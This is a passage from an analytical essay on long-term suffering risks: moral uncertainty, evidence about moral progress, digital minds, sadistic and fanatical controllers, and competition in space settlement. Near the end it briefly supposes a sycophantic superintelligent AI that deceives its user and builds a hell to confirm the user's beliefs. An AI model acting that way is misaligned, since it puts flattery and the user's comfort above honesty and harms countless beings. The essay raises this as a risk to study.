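The council would choose differently if it could prevent the suffering by giving up less happiness. Suppose a better design for digital workers would cut the suffering in Plan A from 10 units to 0.1 and reduce happiness by only 20 units. A council with a purely symmetric view would refuse, because it would give up at most 9.9 units of happiness. At MacAskill's lower weight, the council would give up to about 40, and at the higher one up to 99, so it would adopt the design. A council this cautious would therefore prevent nearly all the suffering if doing so took less than about 4% of Plan A's happiness,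 but it would prevent none if the only alternative was Plan B.

The choice of scale matters even when safety requires little sacrifice. The original council would need only 0.5% confidence in the suffering-focused view to adopt the new design if the two views were scaled to agree about happiness, but about 51% if they were scaled to agree about suffering.

Moral uncertainty can also reduce the influence of harmful beliefs. If a council gives a 10% chance to the view that each unit of a criminal's pain has a value of +1, and 90% to the view that it has a value of −1, the expected value is −0.8, so the council has a strong reason not to inflict the pain. But if punishing the guilty is enormously important on the retributive view, such as a duty of infinite importance, that view can outweigh the other despite its low probability.

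All three rules take the council's confidence in each view as given. If the biases DiGiovanni describes have led a spacefaring civilisation to give suffering-focused views a 1% chance when they deserve 40%, the council could average correctly and still choose Plan A. If nobody thinks to ask whether the digital workers can suffer, their pain will not appear in the table.

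## Does the history of moral change support trust in the future?

People have overlooked whole classes of victims before, and later generations have recognised them. Slavery was socially accepted for most of recorded history, but it is now illegal in every country. If societies tend to correct mistakes like this, a civilisation that began by ignoring the pain of its digital workers might eventually put a stop to it.

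### The hopeful reading

The philosopher Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle. People once gave weight only to the interests of their family and tribe, later to those of their nation, and eventually, at least in principle, to those of all humans. Singer thinks reasoning can take people further, because stopping at one's own species is as arbitrary as stopping at one's own race.

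Michael Huemer describes how much has changed in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and routinely tortured suspects. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

Huemer calls the direction of these changes liberal, meaning that people have come to see one another as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose needless violence. He doubts that views on so many issues could move the same way by chance, for centuries, in nearly every society. Genes change too slowly to explain it. Racial segregation, for example, was respectable in much of the United States until the 1960s, and proposing it today would end a politician's career.

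Huemer concludes that liberal values have spread because they are correct and people are gradually finding this out. In every generation a few people recognize some of the errors of their time. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Later reformers started from Locke's position and went further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and more often belong to influential professions.

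If Huemer is right, nobody has to see the whole truth, and moral progress should continue for as long as reformers can speak. But he thinks a society may need several centuries to get from horrific values to decent ones. A civilisation that copies minds by the billion could cause a great deal of suffering in that time.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think the outcome depends much more on circumstances. They call concern for outsiders a "luxury good", because it spreads and lasts only where conditions are favourable. They say that physical danger, disease, fierce competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation all work against it. A rich and peaceful future would have few of these problems. However, people's concern for outsiders also shrinks when they only believe they are in danger, and a leader with something to gain can persuade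 them that they are. A manual in Nazi Germany told teachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

### Are the world's values coming together?

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether moral progress so far is a reason to expect agreement later. They cite the World Values Survey, which suggests that as countries industrialise and then move into knowledge work, people care less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression. They add that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

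Countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart if the countries already further along change faster. The survey's answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 show this happening. The spread between countries' average answers tended to grow over time for 27 of 40 questions about values. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

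The table gives examples. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first and latest surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong cover roughly 2000 to 2020.

| Question | Place | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? (share who chose it) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Is divorce justifiable? (average, from 0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
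| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (average, from 0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Across the whole survey, the values of rich Western countries moved away from those of the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. This divergence was fastest in the earlier rounds and has slowed since. Australia and Pakistan, for example, moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30 even as income per person in both rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000.

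This divergence is some evidence against the view that wealth and contact will bring everybody to the same values, but it matters less for the worst suffering. The seven questions on which countries diverged most are about sex, divorce, abortion, obedience and ways of ending one's life, and none is about torture or slavery. Australians and Pakistanis could disagree more than ever about divorce and still both be horrified by a prison camp.

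### Other explanations of the trend

Modern people learned their values from the history they are judging, so they naturally approve of where it led. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone with a different standard might see decline. A total utilitarian, for example, could regret the move to small families. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to be alive.

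Even if the trend is an improvement, it may have causes that won't last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and that different values could easily have spread instead. Modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

Another possible explanation is that liberal societies prospered because they suited economies that depended on educated workers. If advanced AI makes human labour worthless, that advantage will disappear.

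Pressure to conform could also produce agreement. The Mormon Church had treated polygamy as a defining practice, and the American government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their change of view may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that they discovered a moral truth.

Huemer objects that the economic explanation relies on coincidence. Even if industry made slavery inefficient, a different cause must have made votes for women more popular, another must have made war less glorious, and all three must have acted at about the same time.

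Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes were not independent of each other. Slavery was usually racist, so campaigns against slavery and racism were linked. In the United States, campaigners for racial equality and for sexual equality both appealed to rights. After the Second World War, governments negotiated a Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they are unlikely to have written separately. If every change helped to cause the others, nine issues in some 190 countries may amount to closer to one piece of evidence for Huemer's view than to about 1,700.

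Hopster also thinks people can widen their concern without discovering any moral facts, because they dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting may struggle to explain how factory farming differs, and may give up factory-farmed meat. This seems a more dependable reason for hope than the economic one, since people will presumably still want to be consistent in a thousand years. But Hopster accepts that consistency can work in either direction. The dog owner could decide that dog fighting isn't so bad after all, or find some difference that seems to matter. The owner of a factory full of digital workers would have a strong incentive to find such a difference.

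### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

Historians have disagreed for decades about why Britain turned against slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the British gave it up because their Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, since the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century, but that the claim about free-market ideas has held up better. The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's decision to end its slave trade in 1807 "econocide", according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

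The historian Christopher Leslie Brown puts more weight on circumstances. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain already found slavery disturbing and did nothing about it. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says people rarely mobilise around their ethical beliefs. The American Revolution turned this private discomfort into a political issue by giving each side a reason to blame the other for slavery. Quakers had the organisation to take advantage, and the young Thomas Clarkson had enough ambition to make the cause his life's work.

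Brown doesn't think abolition was a natural part of modernisation, and believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He says no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. Coercion by Britain, the strongest naval power of the age, could therefore explain why so many countries gave up slavery, which Huemer finds hard to attribute to coincidence.

Economic change may still have been necessary. Hopster cites work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that campaigners succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery. This fits the evidence about profits better than Eric Williams's account does, because slavery could remain very profitable while the spread of wage labour made it possible to imagine doing without it. By the same reasoning, a campaign on behalf of digital workers might fail until engineers could show that digital workers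 that felt no pain could do the same work.

Drawing on Brown's research, 80,000 Hours argues that if the abolition of slavery had been inevitable, we would expect several lasting campaigns against it to have succeeded. Only one ever did, although slavery was fundamental to ancient Greece, Rome and many later civilisations, and people in many of these societies questioned it.

That is a fair clue, though Britain's success also removed the chance for a second movement to arise independently. The history is consistent with abolition being unlikely in any given century but bound to happen eventually. If, for illustration, a movement had a 5% chance of succeeding each century, slavery would have had a 60% chance of surviving another thousand years, but less than a 1% chance of surviving ten thousand. Abolition would have been almost certain in the long run, but might still have come too late for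 thirty or forty generations of enslaved people. This kind of contingency is compatible with optimism about the distant future only if values stay open to change for long enough.

### Factory farming

There were no factory farms in 1900. By 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day.

This happened during the same century in which empires broke up, women won the vote in many countries and the United States ended legal segregation. Huemer could say that his argument is about moral beliefs, and that nobody came to think cruelty to chickens was admirable. He could also point out that he defines liberalism in terms of the equality of *persons*, which leaves animals out. Both replies protect his argument but make it less useful here, because people's beliefs about persons could keep improving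 while they treated other beings worse and worse.

Brown thinks eating meat is the best analogy for how people once regarded slavery. In his view, people know eating meat is cruel and unnecessary but do it because that is what people do. He wouldn't be surprised if their descendants wondered, in 30, 50 or 120 years, what was wrong with them. If the analogy holds, the movement for farm animals may be roughly where the movement against slavery was in the 1770s, with plenty of unease and very little action.

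Even so, suffering can grow faster than concern about it. Suppose people came to care enough about animals to halve the suffering of each one, but over the same period came to eat ten times as many. They would be better people by most standards, but they would cause five times as much suffering. Digital minds could make this much worse, since they would be easy to copy.

### Victims who cannot speak for themselves

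Many groups have won better treatment by demanding it. They argued, marched, went on strike and built movements, and enslaved people rebelled. Hopster also thinks that moral change came mostly from groups pressing for what they were due, and seldom from experts solving moral puzzles. Chickens can't demand better treatment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that whatever ended past injustices will be enough to end the ones that remain.

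The history of abolition is a little more encouraging than this suggests, because it shows that people with limited sympathy and mixed motives can start a reform on behalf of others. Most of the early British campaigners were not victims of slavery. Brown says none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all the Europeans involved still believed in racial inferiority.

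But these campaigners could show people the victims. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and Clarkson wrote that it seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. Anyone who looked could recognise the figures as human. Footage from a factory farm can have some of the same effect, as the experiments with students suggest. A picture of a data centre would show only rows of metal cabinets, even if the computers inside were running minds that suffered.

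Digital minds, unlike chickens, might be able to talk, but what they say may not show whether they are suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that companies could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them. Other companies might sell programs that feel nothing but plead for mercy, because that appeals to customers. After a few scandals over such programs, people could reasonably stop believing any program that says it is suffering.

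### Williams's argument from past mistakes

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, thinks present-day Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing so widely shared that ordinary people are partly responsible. He has in mind wrongs comparable to victimising about a million people a year.

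One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Almost every past society had some dreadful moral blind spot, and many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams admits that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and he thinks the parents of people living today did not.

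Each moral error that Huemer can show people have corrected is one that earlier generations must have failed to see, so evidence of moral progress also supports Williams's argument.

His other argument uses probability. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a given practice, such as imprisoning so many people, is not a catastrophe, and equally sure about 14 others. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the person should think it more likely than not that at least one of the practices is a catastrophe.

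The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the possible errors are independent. If they exclude one another, as punishing criminals far too harshly excludes punishing them far too leniently, the chance that one of them is real rises to 15 × 5% = 75%. If they all stem from a single mistake, it could be as low as 5%. Williams also counts wrongs that involve little suffering, such as hundreds of thousands of divorcing couples breaking their marriage vows every year.

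Animals fit his argument better. The United States slaughters about 100 million pigs each year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, that is equivalent to killing a million people. Killing 70 billion farmed animals would be a catastrophe on the same scale even if each counted for only one seventy-thousandth of a human.

Williams also gives a stranger example. Most people assume that the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain unites them in one mind. If it instead lets a dominant mind in one half give orders to a second mind in the other, there could be 300 million bored and frustrated captives in the United States whom nobody has ever tried to help. He offers this only as the kind of possibility that most people have never considered.

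His calculation also applies to wiser descendants. If they cut the chance of error on each of the 15 questions from 5% to 1%, their chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 54% to 14%. But new technology raises new questions, and the overall risk falls only if the chance of error on each question shrinks faster than the number of questions grows. With 100 questions and a 1% chance of error on each, the chance of getting at least one badly wrong is 63%, which is higher than our 54%.

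Williams wants people to treat intellectual progress, especially in ethics, as a moral emergency, and to keep their laws and institutions easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress, hoping to prevent a civil war, passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The motive was understandable, but the amendment could have made a moral catastrophe permanent, and it failed only because too few states ratified it.

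### What would strengthen or weaken the argument

The best evidence for a lasting trend would be reforms that the rival explanations don't predict. If a country banned factory farming while animal meat was still the cheapest kind, and no powerful ally was pressing it to do so, neither economics nor conformity would explain much. A ban that came after cheap substitutes had taken over the market would spare just as many animals, but it would be weaker evidence of how people will treat beings whose suffering is still profitable. Referendums on cages and slaughter are likewise better evidence when voters accept higher prices.

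Future rounds of the World Values Survey could help too, particularly if they included questions about cruelty to animals and machines. It would be encouraging if countries with different religions and histories came to agree more on those questions, even as they disagreed about divorce. Buchanan and Powell's account suggests watching what happens in bad times. If people kept their concern for outsiders through a depression, a pandemic or a war scare, that concern would seem less dependent on prosperity and safety.

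If AI takes over most work, it will test the economic explanation, because governments will no longer need educated and contented citizens to make their countries rich. If they kept respecting those citizens' rights anyway, liberal values would have lasted without one of their supposed causes. But the moral change of the last two centuries would look more like a side effect of industry if rights began to erode as soon as workers lost their bargaining power.

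Digital minds may be the hardest test of moral progress. Protecting them early, at real expense and before they had any power to demand it, would have few precedents. A society could instead let companies run billions of them without examining their welfare, even as its record on human rights improved, just as factory farming of chickens expanded while human rights advanced.

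## How likely are controllers who want others to suffer?

Neglect causes most of the suffering on farms and could cause suffering in data centres too. But some people want others to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such people to be rare and the majority to restrain them. That is reassuring only if the people who gain power are much like the majority.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people often gain power. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Hitler had the men behind the 1944 plot against him hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

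Psychologists group four traits as the *dark tetrad*. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, and narcissistic people have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopathic people are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadistic people enjoy causing pain. The traits tend to go together, and mild versions are common, since many people flatter the boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann worry about the few who would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure their position.

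Such people may reach power more often than others partly because they want it more. Narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power and fame, and a candidate willing to lie about rivals can make attacks that an honest one would not. Althaus and Baumann cite studies suggesting that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Even a moderate advantage would add up over successive leaders. Suppose 1% of people are strongly sadistic, and each is five times as likely as anyone else to become head of government. About 5% of heads of government would then be strongly sadistic, and a country with 20 successive leaders would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such leader.

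Sadism is the only one of the four traits that involves wanting anyone to suffer, so malicious controllers should be less common than ruthless ones. A callous, ambitious ruler who doesn't enjoy cruelty would probably treat digital workers the way companies treat chickens. That ruler would be an indifferent controller, though perhaps more willing than most to threaten a compassionate rival.

It is hard to tell from history how much a leader's personality matters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideas may matter more than personality. On the other side, they point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power and used it fairly well. They want psychologists to develop cheat-proof tests for dark traits, so that institutions could screen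 candidates for powerful jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says the problem may be one of the best to work on, but lists it below the organisation's top priorities because there seem to be fewer good opportunities.

### What makes a fanatic

A cruel leader needs followers, and most of them won't be sadists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., February 2026) addresses this side of the problem.

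They define fanaticism by three traits. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, usually because they trust a holy book, party or leader they consider infallible. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and they will use any means to win, including extreme violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. A Nazi who treated racial theory as a hypothesis might change his mind, and a person who hates but won't use violence does less damage. Martin Luther King doesn't fit the definition because, although he had strong moral convictions, he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

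The leaders of fanatical movements have nearly always had strong dark traits, while their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. A richer neighbour might be able to buy off someone who enjoys cruelty, because such people are usually self-centred. Fanatics, by contrast, may be willing to die for their cause and may see any compromise as betrayal, which would rule out most moral trade. They also tend to have larger ambitions, and may want to punish every enemy, however many there are, while a sadist might be content with a few victims.

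### Would people create hell?

*Retributivists* think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people are partly retributive, but they want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent.

To find out how many people have no such limits, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084 of them. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that people ought to create hell if it didn't exist, so that everyone evil would suffer extremely and forever; that there should be a system that inflicts unbearable, endless pain on those who deserve it; and that they themselves would create such a system if they could.

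The researchers also asked participants how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "forever", and what share of humanity deserves to feel it forever. Since any single answer might be careless, the researchers focused on people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves endless pain. The table shows how many participants met all three conditions.

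| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, so wanting eternal punishment doesn't seem to depend on believing in hell. Across all six countries, more than half of participants said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%.

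Wanting to create hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. More sadistic participants were somewhat more likely to want it, but sadism accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Many of those who would create hell probably think of it as justice. The correlations with statements measuring fanaticism were slightly higher, between 0.26 and 0.37, and the highest was for the view that society should always uphold the participant's core principles, whether or not others agree.

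### How far to believe the survey

The table can't be read as a forecast of what people would do. The questions were abstract, and participants hurrying to earn money may have treated them as a chance to disapprove of evil people. Many answers were inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% of participants agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Some participants may have wanted hell as a deterrent and hoped that nobody would end up there.

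The researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the people they surveyed. Some failed attention checks, didn't say they had answered honestly, or gave an impossible age. Others contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 60% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 70% deserve unbearable pain forever. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed these checks. The results were similar but somewhat less retributive under stricter rules, which left 748 people, so careless answers may still be inflating the figures.

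Random clicking can't easily explain all of it. If the question about duration had ten options, someone answering at random would have about a 4% chance of meeting all three conditions (3/7 × 1/10, since almost any answer to the last question would qualify). People who always choose the most extreme answer would meet them more often, but the check for contradictory percentages should have caught many of them.

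Comparisons between countries are less reliable, partly because the researchers recruited the British participants and many of the Americans through one website, and participants in the remaining countries through another. Among Americans, 39% of participants from the first site were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% from the second, which is much closer to the national figure. Professional translators worked on the survey, but words such as "evil" and "deserve" may still mean different things in different languages.

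These results are consistent with Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that majorities restrain cruelty, since at least three quarters of the participants analysed in every country fell outside the worrying group. But a majority can protect victims only where it has power. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting people trade, though he now seems less hopeful about such plans. If 8 billion people shared 20 billion galaxies, each would get two and a half. If 11% of them wanted to create hell and only one in a thousand of those went ahead, that would still be 880,000 people with 2.2 million galaxies between them. To prevent this, Althaus and co-authors want any founding charter for space to ban deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

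### From a wish to a policy

Christianity and Islam teach that God alone created hell and judges who goes there, so most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. Many Christians reject eternal torment altogether, and Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. They do worry about fanatics who misread their religion and try to make its prophecies come true. Islamic State, for example, wasted resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. With advanced technology, similar people might try to build the afterlife their scriptures describe. A superintelligent AI that always told its user what they wanted to hear might even build it without being asked, to make the user's beliefs appear true.

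Secular fanatics could do much the same to traitors or class enemies. Stalin's camps and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison used torture to extract information and frighten people, but the cruelty often went beyond what those purposes required. People who aren't fanatics can feel this urge too. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who generally takes a compassionate view of human behaviour, begins his book *Behave* with a fantasy about torturing Hitler, though he insists he would never want to act on it.

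Even after a movement had defeated all its enemies, its members might compete to prove their loyalty by calling for harsher punishments and finding new kinds of enemy, as revolutionaries did in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposed executing an enemy instead of torturing them forever could then look like a traitor. Althaus and co-authors admit that this is speculative, and the survey can't show whether anyone would go so far.

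### What the worst atrocities have in common

History is better evidence of what people do once they have power than a survey is. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight. These include the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah's followers waged a holy war in China, and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

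The full dataset covers 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million, and the ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths. The breakdown by motive and type of government covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which total 253 million. Fanatics caused 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatics caused 40 million (16%), while about 15% fall into neither group. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, caused 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian governments caused 30%, and democracies caused less than 3%.

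Fanaticism and totalitarianism overlap heavily, but Althaus and co-authors think fanaticism usually comes first. A person who thinks much of humanity is irredeemably evil has little reason to give everyone a vote. Hitler, for example, set out his racial theories and called for violence in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power.

The results depend partly on what counts as an atrocity. The list leaves out famines that the researchers consider unintended, including those in British India, which killed 25–30 million people, and the one caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Adding both would reduce the fanatics' share of deaths from 69% to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward counted as fanatical, or to about 56% if neither did.

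A count of deaths can also miss suffering. North Korea's government has killed perhaps a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, too few to rank in the top ten. But most of its 26 million people live in misery, nearly half are malnourished, and guards torture prisoners in its political camps.

The list also excludes factory farming, and with it most of the suffering that indifferent people cause. One commenter argued that wild animals suffer at least a thousand times more than the victims of any ideological atrocity, so people who want to preserve nature as it is might do more harm than fanatics. One of the essay's authors saw room for compromise, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz do, because such people might agree to remove the suffering if they could keep the ecosystems. This assumes that future technology will make that possible with few resources and that people will choose to do it.

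### Conquerors and liberal states

Another commenter on the fanaticism essay argued that abolishing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, since the Mongols simply wanted an empire and tolerated other religions. The commenter compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him.

The reply was that a wand would be worth having if it prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities, and that a conqueror has no reason to torment anyone forever. Conquerors might also change their minds or accept a deal. This is convincing about malicious controllers but less so about suffering in general, because conquerors with no interest in cruelty could still work digital minds as hard as colonial rulers worked their subjects.

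The commenter blamed imbalances of power and proposed giving weaker groups the means to fight back. The same author replied that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were unusually peaceful. But peace between states doesn't protect people who are already at a ruler's mercy. Digital workers, for example, could suffer throughout a long peace if nobody with power cared about them.

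An Indonesian reader brought up the massacres of 1965–66, when anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments. The author agreed that the United States shared responsibility, but put most of the blame on fanatical anti-communism. The author argued that liberal governments had to break their own rules and hide what they were doing, and noted that the United States later released the documents. Someone else pointed out that Marxists also defend communism by saying its leaders failed to live up to its principles. The author answered that Leninists intended to give one party all the power, whereas secretly helping to arrange a massacre goes against liberal principles.

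The difference is real, but this defence weakens the atrocity figures as evidence for liberalism. If liberal states count as fanatical whenever they support mass killing, the figures can't show that liberal states are safe from fanaticism. Another reader warned that concern for the distant future could produce fanatics, because someone who expects trillions of future lives might think any means justified. The essay makes a similar admission about effective altruism, the movement many of these writers belong to.

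### Why reflection and obedient AI may not help

Fanatics are worrying partly because, on reflection, they may only wish to be more devout. Althaus and co-authors give the example of a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. If he learned the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. An AI acting in his best interests might spare him that pain and change the world to fit his beliefs.

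Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build a superintelligence that served them properly might also be humble enough to let it examine their values and include everyone else's. Althaus and co-authors reply that fanatics could steal the technology or adapt it from someone else's work. The Nazis built rockets and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more humble.

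Some fanatics should still be easier to reform than Sharon Street's Caligula, whose love of torture involved no mistake. Nazi hatred depended on false claims about race and history, so people who fully accepted the facts would lose much of their reason to hate. Many fanatics do eventually change, as Althaus and co-authors recognise, but it is difficult to get them to start.

Obedient AI could make matters worse. Much work on AI safety aims at *intent alignment*, which means making an AI do what its user wants. That would prevent the AI from pursuing strange goals of its own, but an AI aligned with Stalin would do what Stalin wanted. Tyrants have always needed guards and officials, some of whom refuse orders or quietly help the victims, and a perfectly obedient AI would do neither. Althaus and co-authors therefore think the worst futures may come from fanatics using AI that works as intended,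 rather than from an AI with strange goals, such as the paperclip maximiser.

Developers could instead train AI systems to follow fixed principles, such as honesty and compassion, that no user can override. That would help if reasonable people chose the principles, but a fanatic in charge of the training could base them on *Mein Kampf*.

### Are fanatics likely to gain control?

Althaus and co-authors estimate that 500 million to a billion people (about 6–12% of humanity) are fanatics. They present this as a rough guess based mainly on surveys about ideological violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old. Some of the evidence is weaker. For American Christians, for example, they cite the 20% of adults who agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society, but people can agree with that without supporting violence.

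Fanatics have much less power than those numbers suggest. The essay names only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of world output.

Althaus and co-authors expect fanatics to remain at a disadvantage. Different kinds of fanatic tend to hate one another, which makes their alliances fragile. Hitler and Stalin, for example, cooperated for less than two years. Dogma also leads to mistakes. Germany's wartime nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists they drove out helped to defeat them. The longer it takes to develop very powerful AI, the more these weaknesses should matter.

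But fanatics also have advantages. They are more willing to attempt a coup, to die for it and to terrorise anyone who resists, and most of those who came to power did so by force. They can rise quickly in a crisis. For example, less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust. They can also allow clear thinking in weapons laboratories while forbidding it elsewhere, or steal what they need from freer societies.

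The authors think fanatics are less likely to win completely than to be completely defeated, but they also describe an outcome in between, in which fanatics keep a small part of the universe. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that power would remain divided among several groups after transformative AI arrives. Other powers might then tolerate a fanatical neighbour, as they tolerate North Korea, because intervening would be dangerous or because they believe in leaving other states alone.

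Even a small territory controlled by fanatics could matter, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that fanatics keep 1% of all resources, and that they would spend 1% of their share on punishment. On average, punishment would then use 0.001% of all resources (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a mind built for agony suffers a thousand times as much per unit of resources as a mistreated digital worker, this would be as bad as devoting 1% of all resources to mistreated workers. Indifference would be the greater danger if the expected share of resources devoted to mistreated workers were above 1%, which is easy to imagine in an economy that runs on digital labour. But if painless workers were cheap, as the optimists hope, malice could account for most of the remaining suffering.

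## Could competition or early lock-in settle values before reflection does?

Decision-makers who are indifferent to suffering could gain control without anyone choosing them. If groups that ignore suffering grow faster than groups that try to prevent it, they could come to own most resources, even in a civilisation where most people once cared. Alternatively, whoever held power early could fix values in place while others were still reflecting on them.

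### Two rival settlers

Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that concern for suffering is a handicap in a race to settle space. Buhler imagines two groups that both value happiness, only one of which minds suffering. The group that minds suffering has to consider how its settlements might go wrong and whether to build them at all, while the other can set off at once.

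Suppose that expanding as fast as possible would produce 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of happiness. The group that cares about suffering faces what Buhler calls a *disvalue penalty*, here 3/10, and so has a reason to expand more slowly. The group that doesn't care about suffering has a penalty of zero, although its settlements would contain just as much suffering.

This kind of selection seems weak now. Buhler borrows an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people in rich countries live in an unusual "dream time" when they can value almost anything and still survive. Competition in space might limit which values are compatible with survival.

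Caution could cause a group to lose territory to less careful rivals. In an invented example, two groups set out from stars 10 light years apart, and each star goes to whoever reaches it first. The careful group stops along the way to check that the minds running its factories aren't in pain, so it takes 5% longer than its rivals to cover any distance. In the direction away from its rivals, it starts 10 light years ahead, but its lead shrinks by 0.05 light years for every light year it travels. The rivals overtake it after about 200 light years and claim every star farther out.

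| Extra time the careful group takes | Distance at which its rivals overtake it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200 light years |
| 0.01% | 100,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |

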